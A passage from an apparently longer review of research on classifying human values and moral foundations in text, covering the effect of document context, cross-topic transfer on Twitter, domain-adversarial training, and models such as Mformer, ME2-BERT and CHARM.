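Whether such a gate helps depends on how many correct flags it keeps and how many false alarms it removes. In a hypothetical example, a classifier again finds 12 of 20 true cases and wrongly flags 49 other texts, for an F1 of 0.30. If the gate keeps 70% of the correct flags, about eight remain. If it also removes 70% of the false alarms, only 15 of those remain and F1 rises to 0.39. But the gate reads the same sentence as the classifier, so the same misleading words can cause errors in both. If it removes only 10% of the false alarms, 44 remain and F1 falls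 to 0.23.

Simpler changes worked better. Choosing thresholds on validation sentences raised the score for social versus personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57, and letting several trained classifiers vote raised the score for the growth values from 0.286 to 0.303. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the categories may work as a loose guide during training but not as a strict rule. In a later experiment, they gave classifiers the theory as written definitions instead, and tested whether the surrounding text helps.

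### How much of the document the annotators used

The surrounding text can only improve a classifier's score if it influenced the labels, and descriptions of ValuesML conflict on whether annotators saw that text. Yeste and Rosso (2026) write in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* that annotators labelled each sentence on its own, while Legkas and colleagues write that they saw the complete text. Scharfbillig and colleagues, who ran the project, explain that annotators opened whole texts on an online platform and could choose how many sentences to display at once, including the title.

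The annotators therefore had access to the document, but Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues told them to look for values within one sentence. They were to go beyond it only in exceptional cases, when a very short sentence makes no sense without its neighbour. If a later sentence casts doubt on a value, the label stays, because the reader has already made the connection. When several values seem to fit the same words, however, annotators should prefer the one that the context supports most strongly. Curators also compared similar sentences and gave them the same label unless the context justified a difference.

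These rules suggest that the document should help mainly with ambiguous sentences. They also mean a system can lose points for using context too freely, for example by labeling a sentence with a value that the article expresses two paragraphs later.

### The experiment with sentence, window and document

The competition's winners gave their classifier the two previous sentences and the values in each. During training these values were the annotators' labels, but in the test the classifier had to use its own earlier predictions, so one mistake could lead to another. All their submitted runs included the previous sentences, so the results do not show how much those sentences contributed. The runner-up reached 0.35 without any surrounding text.

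Yeste and Rosso isolated the effect of context by giving the same models three versions of the input: the target sentence alone, the target sentence with up to two sentences on each side, and the document. They tested each version with and without two short passages about Schwartz values. All the models labelled the same 14,569 test sentences from the English translation.

Two of the models were trained classifiers, DeBERTa base (184 million parameters) and DeBERTa large (435 million). For the document version, Yeste and Rosso marked the target sentence and added whole sentences on both sides until they reached 824 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the longest articles probably did not fit in full. They trained each classifier three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. The other three models were Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and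 Mistral Large (123 billion). Their prompt gave one-line definitions of all 19 values but no solved examples.

The table gives the macro-F1 of each combination. "Passages" marks the versions with the added text about values.

| Model | Sentence | Sentence + passages | Window | Window + passages | Document | Document + passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
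| DeBERTa large | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Without the passages, adding the document raises the base classifier's score by 0.025 and the large one's by 0.038, and both improved in all three training runs. For the base classifier, most of the gain comes from the four nearest sentences. Oddly, the large classifier's score falls to 0.207 with that window, then rises to 0.280 with the document. With single sentences, the large classifier does no better than the organisers' much simpler BERT baseline, so its training settings may not have suited it. The base classifier is therefore the better guide to what the document contributes.

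The prompted models did worse with the document than with the sentence alone. Gemma lost 0.017, Qwen 0.044 and Mistral 0.006. Yeste and Rosso suggest that the document distracts these models with unrelated content. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. The models were given a target sentence "and its context" and asked which values "are present", but were not told that values found only in the context do not count. A prompted model has to infer this rule from the instruction, without the thousands of examples that a trained classifier can learn it from.

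This result is weak evidence of what the best prompted models can do with a document, because the three models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones. Yeste and Rosso describe the scores as a floor, since solved examples, step-by-step reasoning or fine-tuning might change the ranking.

### Where the document helps

For the base classifier, the document helps most with hedonism (F1 rises by 0.100), face (0.089) and tradition (0.086). According to Yeste and Rosso, a sentence may name an event or a position without revealing the motive behind it, which the rest of the article can supply. For instance, a sentence saying that a minister declined to comment might concern public image, but only if the article is about a scandal. The score for protecting nature rises by only 0.017, which fits the idea that its vocabulary is enough to identify it. These figures for single values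 are imprecise because the test set has only 125 sentences expressing hedonism and 196 expressing tradition.

The hardest values to classify still scored low with the surrounding document, and freedom of thought did not improve at all. Across every model and input in the experiment, the best score was 0.156 for freedom of thought and 0.133 for interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others).

The average gain of 0.025 understates how much individual labels change. When the document replaces the single sentence, the base classifier changes only 4.3% of its yes-or-no decisions, but it makes 19 decisions per sentence, so 52.8% of sentences end up with a different set of values. Of these, 25% (about 13% of all test sentences) become exactly right, and 18% (about 10% of all test sentences) stop being exactly right. The rest are wrong both before and after.

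### Why passages about values help

The passages came from 58 short texts that Yeste and Rosso wrote: 19 definitions, 25 pieces of advice on labelling and 14 explanations of how values relate or differ. One of them explains that keeping a neighbourhood safe points to personal security and defending a border points to societal security. A program picks the two passages closest in content to the text being classified and adds them to the model's input.

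The passages raised the average score of every model with every kind of input, by 0.013 to 0.030. The gain may depend on the passages fitting the sentence, or any text about values might help by clarifying what the labels mean. To test this, Yeste and Rosso replaced the passages with two drawn at random from the same collection. They retrained the base classifier with the random passages so that it could learn from them as it had from the original ones.

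For the base classifier with the document, the score was 0.285 without passages, 0.311 with random ones and 0.314 with matching ones, so random passages gave nearly all of the gain. Yeste and Rosso explain that the same 58 texts recur throughout training, so the classifier gradually learns the definitions regardless of which ones accompany a given sentence. They did not try passages of the same length on an unrelated subject, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with the definitions.

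Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Random passages raised its score by only zero to 0.008, while passages matched to the sentence added another 0.013 to 0.024. Its prompt already defined all 19 values, so more general information about them was of little use.

Two sentences from one article on immigration show that a matching passage can help or mislead the classifier. In the first, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to maintain its living standards. Given only that sentence, the base classifier chose benevolence. When also given the document and two passages about societal security, it chose societal security, which matches the reference label. Because the document and passages were added together, the example does not show whether the document alone would have been enough.

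In the second sentence, a commissioner admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. Without passages, the classifier correctly chose conformity to rules. With them, it wrongly added societal security. The passages made the classifier more likely to choose the value they described, and in an article about immigration they seemed relevant to both sentences. With the document as input, adding passages corrected only 1.15 sentences for every one it made wrong, a worse ratio than for adding the document itself.

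### Other explanations for the document's effect

Yeste and Rosso did not run an equivalent control for the document, such as surrounding the target sentence with a different article. They acknowledge that part of the gain might come from the length of the input rather than the information in it.

The document may also reveal which team labelled the text. A translated sentence about a budget could come from any country, but the full article usually mentions places and politicians. This helps a classifier because the teams assigned values at very different rates. Annotators found power through dominance in 12.2% of the Hebrew sentences, 1.6% of the English ones and 4.5% overall. Consider a sentence with a 0.18 probability of expressing this value, the threshold Yeste and Rosso used. If everything else is equal, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.39 when the document shows that the text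 was Hebrew, and lowers it to 0.07 when it was English. The document can therefore change the classifier's answer without clarifying what the sentence means.

Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from the clue about the annotation team. Replacing the document with another article from the same country would keep that clue but remove the relevant content. If the score stayed at 0.285, the classifier would have gained nothing from the article's meaning. A gain that came from the clue would also disappear on a new source whose annotators had different habits.

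The gain from adding the surrounding document is also small, about the same as the difference between two DeBERTa classifiers that read only single sentences from the same translation. Yeste, Rosso and a co-author had entered one of these in the 2024 competition, and its scores for the 19 values average about 0.29. The other, the sentence-only classifier in the later experiment, averages 0.260.

The winners' best runs on the translation average 0.36, well above the 0.314 that DeBERTa reached with both the document and the passages. Those runs used larger models and a separate threshold for each value, whereas Yeste and Rosso used a single threshold for all values to keep their comparisons equal. Their experiment still shows that the document helps the classifiers they tested. A stronger classifier might gain less, because better training might let it infer from the sentence some of what the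 weaker one gets from the document.

### Labels for emotion and topic as context

Researchers can also add information about how someone reads a text. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) uses labels for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic to predict which values an individual annotator will see in a text. The texts come from a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which residents gave reasons for their choices. The annotators agreed well on the topics but much less on sentiment, emotion, arguments and values.

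This setting differs from ValuesML, where a curator reduces the annotators' opinions to one set of labels. If two people disagree about whether a resident sounds angry or worried, their labels contain information about the readers as well as the text. Such labels may help predict that one reader will see a concern for fairness where another sees a concern for security. Any improvement would come partly from information about the reader, so it would not show that a classifier needs more context to understand the text.

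## Training on six Twitter topics and testing on a seventh

In 2022, Liscio and colleagues ran the first broad experiment that tested a classifier on a topic left out of its training, using the seven topics of the Twitter corpus. "Context" here means the topic, since every text is a tweet. Their classifier used BERT (110 million parameters), then the state of the art for classifying text. Much stronger models have since replaced BERT, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it compares four ways of training the same model on the same tweets.

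### The four ways of training

Liscio and colleagues used each of the seven topics in turn as the target. For each target, they trained four classifiers: one on the other six topics, one on the target alone, one on the other six and then on the target, and one on all seven mixed together. They tested each of the 28 classifiers both on its target and on the other six topics.

When training and test tweets came from the same topic, they split the tweets into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeated this until each part had been the test set, and averaged the ten results. A classifier trained only on the target topic therefore learned from about 4,000 to 5,000 tweets, while the other six topics supplied close to 30,000.

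Macro-F1 here covers all 11 labels, including nonmoral, so a classifier that finds no values can still reach 9.1 out of 100 by getting the nonmoral tweets right. Judging by the baseline figures, micro-F1 is calculated the usual way, by pooling the counts for all labels, so the nonmoral label dominates it.

The table gives the averages over the seven targets, with micro-F1 first and macro-F1 second.

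| Training | Tested on the target | Tested on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Other six topics | 64.8 / 45.1 | 73.4 / 66.1 |
| Target only | 73.1 / 46.7 | 53.3 / 30.7 |
| Other six, then target | 74.2 / 54.2 | 66.2 / 54.9 |
| All seven together | 73.5 / 53.3 | 73.3 / 66.2 |
| None (everything labelled nonmoral) | 46.0 / 5.6 | 45.9 / 5.9 |

### Six other topics against the target's own tweets

The classifier trained on the other six topics scored 1.6 points lower on macro-F1 than the one trained on the target topic (45.1 against 46.7), and eight points lower on micro-F1. The results by topic help explain why the gap is so much larger on micro-F1.

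| Target | Other six topics | Target only | Other six, then target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 63.7 / 57.9 | 68.0 / 56.8 | 69.4 / 67.0 |
| Baltimore protests | 63.2 / 29.2 | 71.4 / 23.5 | 72.1 / 37.4 |
| Black Lives Matter | 76.1 / 75.3 | 84.4 / 84.6 | 84.6 / 85.5 |
| Hate speech | 83.9 / 8.7 | 92.2 / 9.0 | 92.2 / 9.2 |
| 2016 election | 63.4 / 54.8 | 70.9 / 52.6 | 72.9 / 65.2 |
| #MeToo | 54.3 / 51.3 | 59.4 / 55.9 | 61.4 / 59.3 |
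| Hurricane Sandy | 49.2 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 44.6 | 66.7 / 55.6 |

For every topic, training on the topic itself gives a higher micro-F1 than training on the other six. Training on the other six gives the higher macro-F1 for All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests and the election, probably because some values are rare in those topics. Only 17 Baltimore tweets are labeled authority, too few to learn from, compared with 1,567 in the other six topics. A classifier trained on the other six has enough examples of authority, but it doesn't learn which values are most common in the Baltimore tweets or how many of those tweets are nonmoral, which lowers its micro-F1 more than its macro-F1.

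The other six topics also have the advantage of supplying about six times as many tweets. Liscio and colleagues did not test a mixture of six topics cut down to the size of one, which would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. Their appendix offers some indirect evidence. Training on only three source topics gave an average of 65.0/45.2 on the target, about the same as training on six, so doubling the data gained nothing. But they chose the three topics for each target by how well each had worked in earlier tests involving that target, and three random topics might have done worse.

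For every target except hate speech, training on all of the other six topics gave a higher macro-F1 than training on the best single topic. The difference was largest for Black Lives Matter, where a classifier trained on All Lives Matter, the best single source, scored 55.4 and one trained on all six topics scored 75.3.

Training on one topic and testing on the other six was harder still, with averages of 53.3 and 30.7. Liscio and colleagues call this just marginally better than labelling everything nonmoral, which is harsh for the macro-F1, since its baseline is only 5.9. The classifiers trained on the Baltimore and hate-speech tweets failed, and without them the averages rise to 58.1 and 39.4.

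Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, published a similar test on the same seven topics within weeks, and their results favour training on the other topics more strongly. Their BERT classifier scored higher on all seven targets when trained on the other six topics than when trained on the target, with an average F1 of 0.76 against 0.71. The amount of training data may explain why these results conflict with the micro-F1 scores above. Huang and colleagues reserved 80% of each target for testing. If they did the same for the classifier trained on the target, it learned from at most a fifth of the topic, while Liscio and colleagues used nine tenths. Huang and colleagues also tuned the classifier trained on the other topics with labelled tweets from the target, so the target was not entirely new to it.

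A better language model does not clearly reduce the drop in performance on a new topic. Liscio and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler models, fastText and an LSTM (an older kind of neural network). BERT transferred best, with a macro-F1 of 30.7 when trained on one topic and tested on the other six, compared with 21.4 for fastText and 14.9 for the LSTM. But BERT also did better on the topics it had trained on. When the models were trained on the other six topics instead of the target topic, micro-F1 fell by 8.3 points for BERT, 9.9 for fastText and 3.7 for the LSTM.

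### Adding a few hundred labelled tweets

Training on the other six topics and then on the target gave the best average score on the target, 74.2/54.2. Micro-F1 was only one point higher than with training on the target alone, but macro-F1 was 7.5 points higher, which fits the idea that the other topics mainly help with rare values. Mixing all seven topics worked about as well but takes roughly six times as long as the second stage of sequential training, which matters to someone who often adapts an existing classifier to new topics.

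Few researchers have the resources to label thousands of tweets on a new topic, so Liscio and colleagues also tried training on 10%, 25% and 50% of the target topic's tweets. After training on the other six topics, a classifier needed only 10% of the target tweets, about 440 to 560, to match one trained on 90% of them and no other topics. Compared with using no target tweets, adding this 10% raised micro-F1 by 7 points and macro-F1 by 6.

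This supports what Hoover and colleagues advised when they released the corpus, which was to label some tweets from the new topic and add them to the existing ones. But 500 tweets may not be enough elsewhere. The result is an average over the seven topics, and a tenth of the Baltimore tweets contains only one or two examples of authority. Hoover and colleagues also chose most of the tweets for their similarity to moral words, so someone who labels 500 tweets from an unfiltered stream will find fewer values.

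### What the classifier loses

When a classifier is trained on a new topic, it gets worse at the earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. After training on the target, the average score on the other six topics fell from 73.4/66.1 to 66.2/54.9. Macro-F1, the second number, dropped by 11 points, 7 of them after training on only 10% of the target data. Training on all seven topics together from the start avoided the loss, with a score of 73.3/66.2 on the six.

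How far scores fall on the other topics depends on the new topic. Training on Black Lives Matter lowered the score on the other six by 2 points of micro-F1 and 7 of macro-F1, while training on hate speech lowered it by 15 and 25. In the single-topic tests, a classifier trained on the hurricane tweets scored 65.3/44.6 on its own topic. After further training on hate speech it scored 26.9/4.4, close to the 26.4/4.0 it would get by labelling every hurricane tweet nonmoral. More than nine in ten of the hate-speech tweets are nonmoral, so the model can reduce its training penalty by lowering the probability of every value, whatever the tweet contains.

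The classifier may therefore still recognise values but score them too low to pass the threshold for reporting them. On the six earlier topics, the share of errors in which it labelled a moral tweet nonmoral rose from 26% to 39%, which fits this explanation. If the classifier still ranks the tweets well, lower thresholds would recover much of the lost performance. AUC would measure this ranking, but Liscio and colleagues report only F1.

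A language model's score can fall even when it retains the knowledge being tested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then on new ones. When the new answers resembled only one set of the old ones, recall of the other set collapsed and then partly recovered, even though the model never saw those facts again. The new training had shifted all the old representations in the same direction, and subtracting this shift prevented the collapse. There was also a slower, lasting loss of individual facts. The hate-speech tweets are similarly one-sided, since nearly all of them have the same label, but these findings about facts may not hold for values.

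Performance also fell when the classifier trained on hate speech first and then on one of the other six topics. Its macro-F1 on the second topic averaged 24.9, compared with 53.0 when it trained on that topic alone. This is surprising, because the second stage used thousands of tweets from the target topic, and Liscio and colleagues do not explain it. The hate-speech tweets did not cause such a drop when they were mixed with tweets from five other topics.

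### The Baltimore and hate-speech tweets

We can learn little about transfer from the hate-speech scores. Macro-F1 on these tweets stayed between 8.7 and 9.3 however the classifier was trained, which is about what a classifier that finds no values would score. The set has about 4,900 tweets, of which annotators labelled four as fairness, five as purity, seven as subversion and nine as care. If a researcher splits such a set into ten parts, at least six contain no fairness tweet. Scoring software usually counts the F1 for fairness as zero in those parts, so even an excellent classifier would have a low macro-F1.

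The labels of the Baltimore tweets are also very skewed, though less extremely. Hoover and colleagues started from all tweets sent from cities with protests, whatever the subject, and 68% of those they kept are nonmoral. Betrayal appears in 11% of the Baltimore tweets and 3% of the others, while authority appears in 0.3% of the Baltimore tweets and 5% of the others. These differences in prevalence alone can lower F1. The classifier trained on the other six topics had a micro-F1 of 63.2 on Baltimore, slightly below the 64.8 for labelling everything nonmoral. Its macro-F1 was 29.2, against 7.4 for that baseline, so it did find some of the values.

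### Which mistakes the classifiers make

Liscio and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. When a classifier was trained on six topics and tested on a seventh, 35% of its errors were moral tweets labelled nonmoral, 32% were nonmoral tweets labelled moral, and 30% were moral tweets assigned a value from the wrong foundation. Only 3% confused a virtue with the opposite vice. When classifiers were trained on one topic and tested on the other six, moral tweets labelled nonmoral made up a larger share of the errors (42%), probably because the classifiers had learned only how values are expressed in that one topic.

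Some of these errors are matters of opinion, since the classifier may agree with an annotator whom the majority outvoted. When classifiers were trained and tested on the same topic, at least one annotator agreed with them in 80% of the errors. The share fell to 60% for classifiers trained on the other six topics, and to 50.5% for those trained on one topic and tested on the other six.

Liscio and colleagues conclude that most errors are not severe, but they do not report how often a randomly chosen wrong label would also match some annotator's opinion, so this is hard to judge. The drop from 80% to 60% is more informative, because both figures come from the same tweets and annotators. The classifier mostly errs where people also disagree when the topic is familiar, but on a new topic more of its errors are labels that no annotator chose, so disagreement between readers cannot fully account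 for the lost accuracy.

They also found that annotators had been unanimous in 37% to 43% of the correct predictions, and inferred that classifiers reliably get clear cases right. The figures do not establish this, because they give the share of correct predictions that were unanimous, not the share of unanimous cases that the classifier got right.

### What else changes with the topic

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the seven "domains" in this experiment are only topics within one Twitter dataset. This makes the results easier to interpret, because the platform, language, list of values and coding guide stay the same, and all the annotators come from the same group of students. A lower score on a new topic therefore cannot be due to longer texts or a different labelling project.

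The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of topic, however. Hoover and colleagues collected the hurricane tweets by hashtag, the election tweets from followers of the two candidates and three newspapers, and the hate-speech tweets by searching for words from a list. The hurricane tweets date from 2012, four years before the election. Each hurricane tweet had three annotators, while election tweets usually had four and Black Lives Matter tweets usually had five. A label needs the support of at least half the annotators, which means two out of three for a hurricane tweet but only two out of four for most election tweets.

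Some of the topics also overlap. Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter and the Baltimore protests all involve arguments about race and the police, so a model tested on one of them has still been trained on two related topics. The hurricane isn't closely related to any other topic, and it has the largest loss in micro-F1 from training on other topics, 16 points. But #MeToo isn't closely related to any other topic either, and its loss is only 5 points, so overlap is at best part of the explanation.

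Because all the texts are tweets, the results may also overstate performance on other platforms. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), classifiers trained on tweets found only about 4% of the Reddit comments that annotators had labelled as care.

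## Training methods meant to hold up on new kinds of text

A classifier trained on one platform can learn patterns specific to that platform along with the values, and those patterns may be useless or misleading elsewhere. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training on several sources, removing information about the source, and adding information about emotions, events or moral theory. Most of this work uses the moral foundations because several labelled corpora exist for them. "Context" here still means the domain, but a new domain is often a different platform or genre, not just a new topic on Twitter.

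### Pooling several sources

The simplest method is to train on several labelled corpora together. A cue for care that works only on Twitter is less useful to a classifier that also has to label news and Reddit comments, so training should favour cues that work in all three. Combining corpora also exposes the classifier to more vocabulary.

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer this way, from 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences. It consists of five copies of RoBERTa-base (about 125 million parameters), each trained to recognise one foundation. A single model that predicted all five had an AUC 11% to 19% lower. On unseen texts from the three sources, Mformer's AUC is 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the foundation.

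They then tested Mformer on four outside datasets without further training. On 320 arguments from debate websites, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86. On two large collections of "rules of thumb" (one-sentence norms about how to behave), it was 0.70 to 0.80 for rules about everyday life and 0.65 to 0.75 for rules drawn from chatbots' answers. On the last dataset, 115 vignettes that each describe behaviour violating one foundation, it was 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty. The loyalty score was lower partly because Mformer misclassified some loyalty vignettes as authority, such as one about a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team.

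Nguyen and colleagues blame the weaker results on poor labels for the rules of thumb. For example, Mformer gives a high care score to a rule that people should temper honesty with compassion, but the dataset doesn't label it as care. Poor labels can only be part of the explanation, since later models score higher on the same labels.

The tests show that Mformer works on unfamiliar text, but they don't isolate the effect of pooling the training data. In most of them, the next-best model was a logistic regression trained on the same pooled data, so Mformer's lead (up to 17% on the debate arguments) reflects the benefit of fine-tuning a language model.

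A more direct test of pooling gave mixed results. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, trained BERT on various combinations of four datasets and tested it on a dataset left out of training. The four were the Twitter corpus, tweets about COVID-19, tweets by members of the US Congress, and the eMFD news corpus. On the COVID-19 tweets, BERT had an F1 of 0.57 after training on the Congress tweets alone, 0.51 when they added the Twitter corpus, and 0.49 when they added the news as well. On the Twitter corpus, adding COVID-19 tweets to the Congress tweets raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.35, but also adding the news returned it to 0.31.

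The news segments in the pool outnumber those two sets of tweets by about eight to one. The news annotators also looked for only one foundation per article, unlike the Twitter annotators, so pooling the data can give similar sentences different labels. Pooling worked better in the experiment by Liscio and colleagues, where training on six Twitter topics usually beat training on the best single one, but those topics shared a platform and a coding guide.

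### Training the model to hide the source

Guo and colleagues tried to fix this with domain-adversarial training. The encoder, the part of the network that turns a text into a list of numbers, feeds two classifiers. One predicts values and the other guesses which dataset the text came from. The second classifier is the adversary: it learns to guess well, while the encoder learns to produce numbers that make it guess badly. Leaving out two safeguards, the encoder minimises

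L = L_value − λL_domain,

where L_value is the penalty for wrong values, L_domain is the penalty for wrong guesses about the source, and λ sets how much the second counts. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. If this works, a tweet and a news sentence about care end up with similar representations, and the value classifier can apply what it learned from one to the other.

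The method needs texts from the new domain, without value labels. Guo and colleagues mixed texts from the test domain into every training batch, so the domain was less new to their model than the four outside datasets were to Mformer. Getting the same benefit on another collection requires training the model again.

A strong adversary can also erase information that the value classifier needs. Guo and colleagues therefore trained without the adversary for the first 15 passes through the data and penalised the encoder for moving too far from its original output.

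Making domains indistinguishable also causes errors when a value is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose that 40% of texts in one domain and 10% in another express care. If the encoder makes the two domains indistinguishable, the value classifier flags the same share of texts, q, in both. Its error rate is then at least |q − 0.40| in the first domain and |q − 0.10| in the second, and these add up to at least 0.30 whatever q is. Guo and colleagues also tell the value classifier which domain a text comes from, so in principle it can treat the domains differently. But it has no labelled texts from the new domain to learn from.

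To deal with uneven labels, they penalized the model w times as heavily for missing a true case as for a false alarm, where w is the number of training texts without the value divided by the number with it. The table shows how much each change added to the F1 score when the model trained on the other three datasets. Scores are averaged over the ten virtues and vices, with more weight on the common ones.

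| Test data | Plain pooling | With adversary | With adversary and weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Congress tweets | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The adversary adds only 0.01 to 0.03, about as much as scores vary between training runs. The weighted penalty adds 0.05 to 0.10. Plain pooling is also a weak baseline, because an older method that compares a text's words with a moral dictionary scored 0.38 on the Twitter corpus and 0.17 on the news without training on labelled texts.

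The weighted penalty mainly makes the classifier readier to report a value. If ordinary training would give a text the probability p, training with the weight w ideally gives

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

This exceeds 0.5 when p exceeds the value's prevalence in the training data. Ordinary training with a lower threshold for each rare value should therefore have the same effect.

Results for individual values fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues trained on the COVID-19 tweets, which are mostly about care and harm, and tested on 370 Congress tweets. With the adversary alone, F1 was zero for six of the ten virtues and vices. With the weighted penalty added, the model found 97% of the tweets about authority, but its precision was 0.12, so it flagged roughly 290 of the 370 tweets. Its F1 for authority was 0.21, barely above the 0.18 from flagging every tweet. The gain for subversion, from zero to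 0.41, is more convincing, since flagging every tweet would give 0.33. The comparison doesn't include the weighted penalty without the adversary, so we can't tell whether the adversary contributes anything once the penalty is in place.

### A second test of the adversary

Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *MoralBERT*, because they weighted rare values more heavily both with and without the adversary. They trained a separate BERT model for each virtue and vice on data from two of three platforms (Twitter, Reddit and Facebook) and tested it on the third.

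On 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination, average F1 was 0.22 with plain pooling, 0.24 with the adversary, and 0.25 for GPT-4, which was only prompted, not trained for the task. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the three are close. All three are low, though flagging every post for every value would score only about 0.16, based on the published label counts.

The adversary helped just as much on familiar text, raising F1 from 0.45 to 0.48 when Preniqi and colleagues trained on all three platforms and tested on unseen posts from the same mixture. Its benefit may therefore have little to do with new domains. The gap between 0.48 on the mixture and 0.24 on Facebook is also far larger than any gain from the adversary. Some of that gap probably comes from the labels. The Facebook annotators agreed only moderately, and the Reddit corpus doesn't separate virtues from vices,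 so Preniqi and colleagues used a sentiment program to decide, for instance, whether a comment about care counted as care or harm.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer plain pooling to methods that model the domains explicitly. Pooling has no extra settings to tune, doesn't require knowing where a text comes from, and makes it easy to add a new corpus. The adversary adds little in either experiment, so this choice seems reasonable, provided that the researcher also sets sensible thresholds for rare values.

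### Adding emotions and events

ME2-BERT, which Zangari, Greco and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses emotions and events as additional training signals because they might change less between domains than vocabulary does. For example, disgust can accompany degradation in a tweet or a report of a murder trial, so a model that detects disgust might recognise degradation in both.

Its training corpus, *E2MoCase*, is a collection of news paragraphs about 39 controversial legal cases. Greco, Zangari and colleagues (2024) took the articles from a Swiss media archive and translated those not in English. Programs supplied all the labels. One detected emotions, another extracted events, and MoralBERT assigned the moral foundations.

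To check the moral labels, Greco and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT on them and tested it on texts that people had labelled. The table gives micro-F1 over the five foundations.

| Training data | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit corpus | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Twitter corpus | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Legal news with MoralBERT's labels | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Training on news with automatic labels thus worked better on Reddit than training on tweets with human labels, and better on Twitter than training on Reddit comments with human labels. The overlap between training and test data may help explain this. MoralBERT, which labelled the news, had learned from tweets and Reddit comments, so its labels reflect some of the human labelling in the two test corpora. For the same reason, tests of ME2-BERT on these corpora are not fully out-of-domain. The size of the news collection may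 also have helped, since it has about 51,000 paragraphs that mention an event and is larger than either corpus.

The evidence that events help is also weak. Greco and colleagues gave a simple word-based classifier each paragraph along with the words that named its events, such as "murder" or "shoot", and micro-F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.67. But those words were already in the paragraph, so repeating them may only have given them more weight. The labels the classifier predicted also came from MoralBERT, and they do not always match what a human reader would choose.

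### CHARM: theory, evidence and hate speech

Fu and Rizoiu (2026) introduce CHARM in *Less Is Moral*. It adds three signals to a much larger model, the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. They train it in two stages. In the first, it learns the five foundations from 30% of Mformer's training texts and from MFTCXplain, a set of 3,245 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. To save computing, they keep the original weights fixed and train small added matrices, which amount to 0.56% of the model. In the second stage, they freeze all these weights and train new layers on MFTCXplain alone, because only this corpus has the extra labels.

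The first signal comes from Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that traces morality to seven kinds of cooperation: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. CHARM uses a word list to score each text on all seven, then learns how much weight to give each score for each virtue and vice. Because this signal relies on a word list, it has the usual weaknesses of counting words.

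The second signal is evidence, meaning the words that MFTCXplain's annotators marked as justifying their labels. CHARM learns to predict which words people would mark and to give those words more weight. For the third signal, CHARM estimates the probability that a text is hate speech and adjusts its representation of the text accordingly, because hateful posts often use moral language.

The table compares average AUC on data outside the main training corpora. The second column shows GPT-4o mini, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 30% of Mformer's training texts without any of CHARM's signals. The third shows CHARM without MFTCXplain, which supplies the marked evidence and the hate-speech labels.

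| Test data | Mformer | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | CHARM without MFTCXplain | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Rules of thumb, everyday life | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb, chatbot answers | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Vignettes | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | not reported | 0.69 | 0.82 |

CHARM beats Mformer on all five, but its lead on debate arguments is too small to matter. When Fu and Rizoiu repeated that test on different splits of the 320 arguments, AUC had a standard deviation of 0.026.

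Mformer still outperforms CHARM on the Twitter corpus, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.87 and an F1 of 0.77 against 0.72. Mformer was trained on all the training tweets and CHARM on only 30% of them. However, CHARM reaches an AUC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.77 on the same tweets when it is trained without MFTCXplain. The second stage therefore probably reduces its accuracy on ordinary tweets somewhat, by fitting its last layers to a small collection centred on hate speech.

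### Where CHARM's gains come from

On the four English datasets, a larger base model seems to account for most of the improvement. AUC averages 0.77 for Mformer, 0.81 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and 0.82 for CHARM. GPT-4o mini achieves most of CHARM's improvement over Mformer with ordinary fine-tuning, without theory, evidence or hate-speech labels. On the vignettes, both GPT-4o mini and the model that Chen and colleagues only prompted outperform CHARM.

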